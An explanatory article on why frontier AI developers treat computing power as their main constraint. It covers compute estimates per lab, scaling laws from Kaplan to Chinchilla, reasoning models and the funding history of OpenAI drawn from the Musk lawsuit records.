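# Why frontier AI companies built their strategy around computing power

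## What compute is, who has it and what it means for it to be the limit

Compute is the AI industry's word for the computing capacity that developers use to train, study and run their models, and for the hardware that supplies it. A model here means a program, like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Setting those numbers takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and so does running the model afterwards. From about 2019, the companies building the most capable models, often called frontier developers or labs, came to treat access to compute as the main limit on how fast they could improve and grow.

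Five American developers have the most compute. AI is the whole business of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of much larger firms, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. In October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus ahead of selling shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as writing that its ability to build frontier models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Companies use a prospectus to list whatever could hurt the business, so this is good evidence that Anthropic depends on compute, which nobody disputes. Whether compute is what holds the company back is a harder question, and answering it requires defining some terms first.

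### Operations, chips and watts

The smallest unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that can have decimal points. Developers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The chips they use, called accelerators, perform many of these operations at once. The main kinds are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Nvidia's H100, for years the industry's standard accelerator, can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that is good enough for much AI work. At that rate, it would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations in a day.

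Labs run several kinds of chip at once, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. The research group Epoch AI, the source of most public estimates in this area, converts mixed fleets into H100-equivalents. For each kind of chip, it divides the chip's peak speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of one. These ratings are based on specification sheets, and two fleets with the same rating can do different amounts of useful work.

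People who build data centres measure compute by the electrical power it draws, so a gigawatt of compute is capacity that draws a billion watts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares that to the power needed for roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

Getting from watts to chips takes one division, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) has the numbers for it. An H100 with its share of the server around it draws 1,275 watts. Networking and other computing equipment adds about 14%, which brings the total to 1,453 watts. So one gigawatt runs:

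1,000,000,000 W ÷ 1,453 W ≈ 688,000 H100s

The GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, needs 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. A gigawatt runs about 478,000 of them, equivalent to 1.21 million H100s. The same electricity yields about three-quarters more computing on the newer chips, so gigawatts are a poor guide to computing power unless the age of the chips is also known. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had roughly three older chips for every two newer ones at the end of 2025. With that mix, a gigawatt comes to about 945,000 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts to 1.8 million. Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million because it also allows for some still older chips and for uncertainty about what OpenAI's gigawatts cover. Some companies quote the power of the computing equipment alone, while others quote that of the whole building with its cooling, which can be 1.1 to 1.7 times as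 much. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI meant the equipment alone.

### Training, experiments and inference

Labs use this hardware in three ways. The first is training, the computation that produces a model. The developer feeds in data, measures how far the model's output is from the right answer, adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. The final training run, which produces the released version, can use many chips at once. Meta used 16,000 H100s for Llama 3 405B, a frontier-scale model released in 2024.

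Before a lab commits that much hardware to one run, its researchers train small models to compare methods, generate artificial data for later training, and build larger models that the company never releases. Research compute is the computing power used for this preliminary work and for the final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more compute on the preliminary work than on the final runs in 2024.

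Inference is running a finished model. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, accelerators compute the answer piece by piece, so the work grows with the number of users and how much each asks for. A lab's own staff also use inference, as do its agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves.

For the most part, the same chips can do all three jobs. An accelerator serving customers this morning could run an experiment tonight, so a lab short of capacity has to decide which matters more.

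### Renting and owning

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company. Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google through 2025 and has since added others, including SpaceX. They rent mainly because they are young companies whose hardware plans cost far more than they earn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* points out that when Anthropic announced a $50 billion American infrastructure programme in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Renting spreads the cost over years and leaves land, power connections and construction to companies that already know how to handle them.

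When Google and Meta began competing in AI, they already had data centres and the profits to build more. Meta's advertising business brings in over $200 billion a year. Both also had another use for accelerators, in the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

Owning computing power costs less per unit than renting it, at least for Google. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepMind's compute costs less than half of what a lab pays to rent Nvidia chips, because Google designs its own chips and no cloud company takes a margin. Labs that rent also depend on companies they compete with. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first. Anthropic has begun to arrange dedicated data centres under the name Anthropic Direct, but it will still lease them from partners who find the sites and run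 the buildings.

A lab inside a large company has to share the company's computing power with other uses. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google owned around five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total. But roughly half of Google's AI compute went to its cloud business, which rents capacity to outsiders and serves business users of Google's own Gemini models. At Meta, outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that recommendation systems took about half. SpaceX has rented out all of Colossus 1, its first data centre in Memphis, to Anthropic.

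### How much the five developers had

Ownership of compute is a poor guide to who uses it, so Epoch AI estimated use directly. Its September 2026 figures cover research, training and inference combined at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Main owner of the hardware | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud companies | OpenAI's own power figures |
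| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google | Google's chip stock and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud companies | An OpenAI memo on Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta | Meta's chip stock and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX | SpaceX's statements about its Memphis sites |

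Epoch AI calculates each range by drawing many random values for each uncertain quantity, working out the total each time, and reporting the span from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others. OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because a separate calculation from its reported $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 gives almost the same answer, 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure is based on a memo to investors from OpenAI, which is a competitor and not a neutral source. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips, or the two figures may reflect different accounting. The DeepMind and Meta figures are least certain about how much of the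 parent company's fleet the lab gets, an estimate that Epoch AI admits involves "significant guesswork".

The estimates also depend on whether they include the computing capacity cloud companies use to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms. Epoch AI includes it for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which doesn't. This choice could change either estimate by 10 to 25%.

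So the order at the top is uncertain, and OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than DeepMind or a good deal less. Epoch AI is much surer that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025. These fleets also grow fast. OpenAI's grew 17-fold in two years, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. At that pace, a ranking from December 2025 may already be out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's costs for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with a reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion for all of 2025.

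The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that around 16 million H100-equivalents of AI compute were operating worldwide at the time, which would give the five a little under 40%. The world figure assumes that chips go into service three months after they are sold. If they take six months, it falls to about 12 million and the share rises towards half. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, image and video generators, and models from smaller developers. The September estimates don't include Chinese labs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers and China had 15%.

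### The largest bill

Compute is also what these companies spend most on. Epoch AI broke down the costs of three developers for which it could find figures. Compute made up 70% of Anthropic's $9.7 billion in costs in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to research and training and $2.7 billion to inference. It made up 57% of costs at MiniMax and just over 61% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their finances to list their shares in January 2026. Staff accounted for 15% of costs at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai.

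The Anthropic figures for 2025 come from press reports of the company's projections. Compute's share of spending is lower in its filed accounts for 2026, though still the largest. Compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, a little over half of the $10.6 billion in total operating expenses reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

A large expense may not be what limits a company's output, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a restaurant may spend more on rent than on anything else but be unable to serve more customers because it has too few cooks.

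### When an input is the limit

Economists call an input a binding constraint when its shortage is what currently limits output, so that more of it raises output while more of the other inputs adds little. Take an imaginary lab in which every experiment needs one researcher and 100 accelerators for a week. The number of experiments it can run each week is

min(researchers, accelerators ÷ 100)

If each experiment needs one researcher and 100 accelerators, a lab with 50 researchers and 3,000 accelerators can run 30 experiments at once. Compute is the limit, so hiring ten more researchers would not raise that number, but adding 1,000 accelerators would raise it to 40. Once the lab has 5,000 accelerators, researchers become the limit and any further chips sit idle. The limit can also change without the lab buying anything. If someone finds a way to run each experiment on 50 accelerators, the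 original 3,000 are enough for 60 experiments, and the lab has too few researchers to run them all. This calculation does not include chip prices or salaries.

Real labs are less rigid than this. A researcher with too few chips can run smaller experiments or plan them more carefully, so extra staff usually add something even when hardware is scarce. The question is then how much a shortage of compute holds the lab back, and the answer can differ between parts of the same company. A lab might have plenty of hardware for research and too little to serve its customers, and six months later the reverse might be true.

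If compute is the limit, outsiders should be able to see signs of it, most publicly when labs ration customers or turn them away. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the big cloud companies were on track to invest nearly $700 billion that year. Rationing is weaker evidence when labs sell below cost, because low prices can themselves create excess demand.

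If compute is the limit, research ideas inside the labs should be waiting for hardware. A queue alone is weak evidence, though, because nearly every researcher would like more chips if somebody else pays for them. A short queue of very good experiments would be much stronger evidence than a long queue of mediocre ones.

Finally, if compute is the limit, a company should sell more, complete more experiments or build better models once a new data centre opens. This comes closest to testing the definition, but the result is hard to interpret because labs seldom change one thing at a time. A company that opens a data centre and releases a better model in the same quarter cannot easily tell which brought in the customers.

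The real limit could be algorithms, researchers or data rather than compute. Better algorithms let a lab reach the same capability with less compute, so a shortage of good methods, or of people who can invent them, might matter more than a shortage of chips. In 2025 Meta spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, while its own chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the new lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Training also needs suitable data, which may run short.

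Power and money are hard to separate from compute as possible limits, because a lab needs both to obtain and run chips. Chips that a company has already bought can sit in storage waiting for an electricity connection, and a lab that cannot raise funds cannot rent chips. In both cases the lab will look short of compute, but offering it more chips would not help. Demand can also be the limit. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. A lab whose customers did so would soon have more capacity than it could sell.

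## Why more training compute was expected to produce better models

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers argued for larger training runs, citing first the history of AI and then measurements of language models. The measurements mattered more for budgets because they let a lab estimate what a larger run would achieve before paying for it.

### A trend and an essay

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how much computation had gone into training well-known AI systems since 2012. The computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than 300,000-fold. Under Moore's law, by which computing power doubles about every two years, it would have grown 7-fold. Better chips explained part of the difference, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

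Where a system's designers had published enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed they probably achieved, usually a third. AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, trained for five or six days on two gaming GPUs:

2 chips × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

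An H100 at its peak speed would need about four minutes for that.

The chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, plotted compute against time but didn't show how well the systems worked. OpenAI had also picked systems that used a lot of compute for their time. The trend was therefore good evidence that leading researchers believed in larger training runs, but weak evidence that larger runs produced better systems. OpenAI also listed important results that had needed very little compute, including the transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all later language models. Training it took about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/900 of OpenAI's estimate for a machine-translation system in the same analysis.

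OpenAI thought the growth in training compute could continue for several more years, mainly because the largest runs still used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while worldwide spending on hardware was about $1 trillion a year.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from the history of AI that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Many chess researchers had tried to write human understanding of the game into their programs, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later, and Sutton saw a similar pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. Built-in human knowledge helped at first and then stopped helping, while search and learning kept improving as computers got faster.

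Sutton chose these cases after the fact, and his essay gives no way to calculate how much a system would improve with ten times the compute. He also attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. Falling prices are a good reason to choose methods that can use more compute later, but not obviously a reason to buy a lot of it now.

### The first scaling laws

In January 2020 a group mostly at OpenAI measured the relationship between training compute and model performance. They studied language models, which learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Researchers score these predictions by their loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 3 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 5% every time, and a loss of 2 corresponds to about 14%.

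Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The smallest had 768 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the largest had 1.5 billion. The amount of text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. As long as a run had enough data and a model of the right size, its loss followed a simple formula:

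L(C) = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The value of C₀ depends on how the researchers divide text into tokens. The formula held while compute grew about a hundred-million-fold. Similar formulas linked the loss to the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and to the number of training tokens, with an exponent of 0.095. The shape of the network mattered much less. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of its width to its depth 40-fold only slightly affected the loss.

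They also had a short way of calculating how much compute a run needs. To process one token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2N operations for a model with N parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes 6N per token. For a run on D tokens:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The exponent of 0.050 determines what extra compute buys. With ten times the compute, the loss is multiplied by

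10^−0.050 ≈ 0.89

so it falls by about 11%. A model with a loss of 3 would improve to 2.67, and the typical probability it gives to the right token would rise from 5% to about 7%. A thousand times the compute would cut the loss by 29%. Halving it would take 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. The returns were very regular, but they were not large.

### GPT-3 as a test of the curve

Four months later, many of the same researchers tested whether the curve continued beyond the models used to fit it. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of similar design on 300 billion tokens each. The smallest had 125 million parameters and the largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion. The loss stayed close to the power law for another hundredfold increase in compute.

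Brown and colleagues also tested whether a lower loss made the models better at other tasks. Average scores across 42 benchmarks rose with model size. On one of these, LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Other researchers had found that increasing a model from 8 billion to 17 billion parameters raised its LAMBADA score by only 1.5 percentage points, and had concluded that adding hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then scored 76%, against a previous best of 68%, and 86% when the prompt included some solved examples.

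GPT-3 showed almost no ability on some other tasks. It correctly restored words spelled backwards 0.4% of the time. It scored 51%, about the same as guessing, on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

GPT-3 was also too expensive to retrain. Its developers had tried to remove benchmark questions from the training text, but a bug left some of them in. Instead of training the model again, they estimated how much those questions had affected its scores.

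### How to divide the compute between size and data

Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their measurements that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model a little over five times larger and use slightly less than twice as much data. Developers followed this advice and trained ever larger models on about the same amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this wasted much of the compute.

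The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They compared the results in three ways, and each time found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a lab should increase both about 3.2-fold.

The two groups disagreed partly because of how they handled the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and a run does best if the rate reaches its minimum just as the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and measured some losses partway through, when the rate was still above its minimum. Separate short runs, with schedules matched to their length, would have had lower losses. Their method therefore made small amounts of data look less useful than they were,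 which distorted the estimate of how fast data should grow with compute. They also relied mostly on much smaller models than the other group did.

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in one formula:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term, 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by its limited training data.

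The DeepMind team then tested the advice at full scale. They trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The table also includes GPT-3 and shows scores on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Compute (6ND) | Loss by the formula | MMLU score |
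|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.00 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.99 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.94 | 67.6% |

Training Chinchilla took almost twice as much compute as training GPT-3, although Chinchilla had only 40% as many parameters. For GPT-3 and Gopher, the penalty for limited data was more than four times the penalty for limited size, so making them larger would have improved them little. Running Chinchilla also took less compute per token than running Gopher, because Chinchilla had fewer parameters.

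The constants in the formula are less certain than the finding that size and data should grow at about the same rate. For Gopher's compute, the formula gives a best size of 40 billion parameters, while one of the other two methods gives 67 billion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, notes that other groups have also found that size and data should grow at similar rates. The best number of tokens per parameter depends on the data, though, and is lower for higher-quality text.

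### From a curve to a purchase

Before scaling laws, people who funded ambitious AI projects usually had to trust researchers to have good ideas, and nobody could predict what the money would produce. With a scaling law, a lab could train a set of small models for a fraction of the budget, fit a curve to their losses, and predict the loss of the full run. It could then show its board or investors that forecast along with the cost, which made a training run look more like a capital investment than a research grant.

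The scaling laws also helped companies estimate how many chips a model would require and what they would cost. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, which takes 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each H100 achieves a quarter of its peak speed, the run needs about 3 million chip-days, or roughly six months on 16,000 H100s, as many as Meta used for Llama 3.

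A lab could also usually afford only one attempt at its largest model. A bad choice of size or data would waste the whole budget, so cheap tests beforehand were valuable. Anthropic still works this way. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, said the team's experiments go to the people who decide on the big training runs and are meant to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute. He also warned that controlled experiments are hard at this scale because too many things change at once.

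Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who worked on both the scaling laws and GPT-3, later co-founded Anthropic and had to raise money on the basis of those laws.

### What a lower loss is worth

Customers pay for work that a model can do, but a scaling law predicts only the model's loss. The loss is an average over every token, including many that are easy or unimportant, so it can fall without much change in the ability a customer needs. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. The formula predicts almost the same loss for GPT-3 and Gopher, yet their MMLU scores are 16 points apart. It describes models trained on DeepMind's text with DeepMind's methods, and GPT-3 was trained differently. Data and methods can evidently make a large difference between models even when their size and token counts predict almost none.

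Revenue is even harder to predict from these formulas. Neither includes prices, competitors or the cost of serving users, so an investor who fully accepted the curve would still have to guess what a better model would sell for.

The returns also diminish. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few per cent. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts smaller gains than Kaplan's, because more compute cannot reduce its first term. It predicts that ten times Chinchilla's compute, split equally between size and data, would lower the loss from 1.94 to 1.86, and that another tenfold increase would lower it to 1.81. The second step uses ten times as much compute as the first but lowers the loss by about 30% less.

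A smaller improvement in a model is not necessarily worth less money. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore turn an unusable product into a useful one. But a lab has to test the model to find out how much accuracy a given fall in loss brings, so the commercial return on more compute was always less certain than the fall in loss itself.

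Results since 2020 have mostly supported the expectation that more training compute would produce better models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that training with more compute, power and data has "consistently led to better performance". Researchers also improved their methods over the same years, and the results alone don't show how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better methods.

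### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 cover pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Labs follow it with post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. For years, post-training used relatively little compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

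That began to change around September 2024 with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Labs train them with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Each attempt uses compute, so a lab with more compute can give the model more attempts at more problems. The lab also needs suitable problems and a reliable way to score the answers, and both take time to build.

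Reasoning models can also use more compute after training to work through a longer chain of steps, which often leads to a better answer. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) advises startups on how to tune the models' "reasoning effort" while managing time and cost.

Longer reasoning changes which model is cheapest to use. An answer takes about 2N operations per token, ignoring some smaller costs. Imagine a model with 70 billion parameters that needs 20,000 tokens to solve a problem, and one with 350 billion that needs only 2,000:

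2 × 70 billion × 20,000 = 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

2 × 350 billion × 2,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

In the Air Street Press interview, Moskovitz argued that a larger model can do the same job with half the compute because it needs fewer tokens. Moskovitz cited work by Noam Brown at OpenAI and expects large models to remain better on both cost and quality. The advantage disappears for simple tasks, where the small model also needs few tokens. The interviewer mentioned that the financial software company Ramp discourages its staff from using a top model to write emails.

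A lab pays for a training run once, but it pays for reasoning every time someone asks a question. Reasoning models therefore gave labs a reason to want more compute as their number of customers grew. A forecast of training loss doesn't help a lab decide how much compute to buy for reasoning.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, OpenAI had trained each numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times more compute than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training to keep up the pattern. Instead, OpenAI very likely used less compute on GPT-5, released in August 2025, than on its predecessor GPT-4.5. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 200 times as much as GPT-3. Yet GPT-5 was clearly the better model. On an index Epoch AI built to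 compare models across benchmarks, the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 equalled about a year of average progress at the frontier.

Epoch AI illustrates the change with a hypothetical in which OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new reinforcement-learning methods, OpenAI could get the same performance from $2 million of post-training and only $20 million of pre-training. This estimate is rough and varies by benchmark. Epoch AI also thinks that tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. In the GPT-4.5 example, tripling post-training would cost another $4 million, while tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million.

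OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments, which cost more on larger models. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors, and Anthropic's models had been better at coding. If this is right, a shortage of compute for experiments helped keep GPT-5 small and shrink its final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was still growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

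Some commentators took GPT-5 as a sign that scaling had ended. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, disagreed and wrote that "pre-training isn't dead". Epoch AI expected the smaller runs to be temporary, because the compute used for post-training could not stay small. By one estimate, labs could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts with a hundredth of the compute used for pre-training would match it in eight months. After that, a lab could increase post-training much further only by increasing its whole training budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5, unless it ran short of good data or of problems to train the model on.

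The forecast appears to have been right. Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026), a Chinese news report on the September launch, describes GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's largest training run, which used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas for pre-training. The total compute in FLOP also depends on the chips' speed and how long they ran.

OpenAI has since released measurements of how well its models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, predict code they did not see in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes them as rare evidence from a closed lab that pre-training still improves models. The measure is essentially the same loss that Kaplan and colleagues used. But OpenAI plotted it against each model's date, not compute, so the chart cannot show how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods or data.

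## How the cost of compute reshaped OpenAI and its rivals, 2017 to 2023

OpenAI's founders concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computers, three years before its researchers published the first scaling laws for language models. At the time, OpenAI was a charity with 55 staff and 600 GPUs. By the end of 2023, it was running a company backed by about $13 billion from Microsoft, and Anthropic had turned to Amazon and Google for funding.

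Much of the evidence about this change comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he founded with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. OpenAI responded by publishing emails among the founders, and a trial in Oakland in April and May 2026 produced more documents and sworn testimony. Because both sides chose documents that helped their case, it matters which side released each one.

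### The emails of 2016 and 2017

OpenAI's founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at a very broad range of activities. They also wanted to build it before Google did. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if someone was going to build AGI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

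At first, OpenAI's founders considered hardware a secondary concern. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI (2024) published, Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas and that ideas came from top people. Massive computer clusters were worth having, he wrote, but "they play a less important role".

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind, partly because of a project to play the video game Dota 2. Labs had long used large clusters to run many experiments at once, which he thought had limited value. Now researchers could link hundreds of GPUs to run one experiment 100 times larger than a single machine could handle, in about the same time. Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. A university lab could compete with Google when Google's only advantage was running more experiments, but he thought the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times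 larger.

A month later he turned this into a plan. He argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of it, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model, so the available hardware limits what they can discover. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run it for a year. After that, hardware spending would have to grow exponentially, though he believed that less than $10 billion would be enough for AGI. Sutskever guessed that Google Brain, Google's in-house AI lab, had around 100,000 GPUs, twenty times as many as he was asking for.

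In the same plan, Sutskever wrote that the lab was "now bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas", which fits less well with the account OpenAI later gave. That November, Brockman estimated in his journal that OpenAI would need at most $150 million in 2018 and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster", in a passage OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). The lab had felt a shortage of compute that year, since Sutskever had asked in June for ten times as many GPUs within two months. But by November, at least in Brockman's view, money for compute was not what limited the lab's progress. The founders expected that it would be, and they began changing the organisation in advance.

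Donations might have covered the first year or two of the plan, but not the later years. The founders had announced $1 billion in funding commitments in 2015, but in an earlier reply to the suit, OpenAI (2024) said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Brockman testified that computing cost about $30 million in 2017 and that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on it in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). At the 2026 rate, those donations would pay for about a day of computing, and the $10 billion that Sutskever thought might be enough for AGI would pay for about ten weeks.

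### A fight over control

By July 2017, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever had agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right form, and over the following weeks they negotiated over a for-profit company. Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares, initial control and the post of chief executive. In September he had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Brockman and Sutskever then wrote to him that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk ended the talks within minutes and said he would stop funding OpenAI until Brockman and Sutskever committed to staying.

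Each proposal that followed was a way to raise the money. Musk suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla, which would have given it an immediate budget of a billion dollars. The founders considered raising $10 billion by selling digital tokens but dropped the idea. Musk left in February 2018, and that December he sent the others an email that OpenAI has often quoted since: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Nine days earlier, Altman had told him that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth.

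Altman had also approached Microsoft, which already sold OpenAI discounted computing on its cloud service, Azure. In the summer of 2017, just after an OpenAI program beat a Dota professional, he asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for far more computing, which he thought might cost $300 million at list prices. The following January, OpenAI asked for another $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits. According to PC Gamer, the Xbox team liked the idea of using OpenAI's methods in games but would not pay for the credits. Nadella complained in an email that Microsoft was only renting out discounted hardware and learning nothing for its own work. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, doubted that a breakthrough was near and wasn't sure what Microsoft would gain from the arrangement.

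Nadella said at the trial that Microsoft could support OpenAI with discounts while its computing bill was small, but not "once the bill started going up", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Microsoft was more willing to invest in a company that might pay a return.

### The capped-profit company of March 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company it called "capped-profit". Investors and employees would share in the profits up to a limit, which for the first round of investors was 100 times what they had put in. OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds. Any profit above the limits would belong to the nonprofit.

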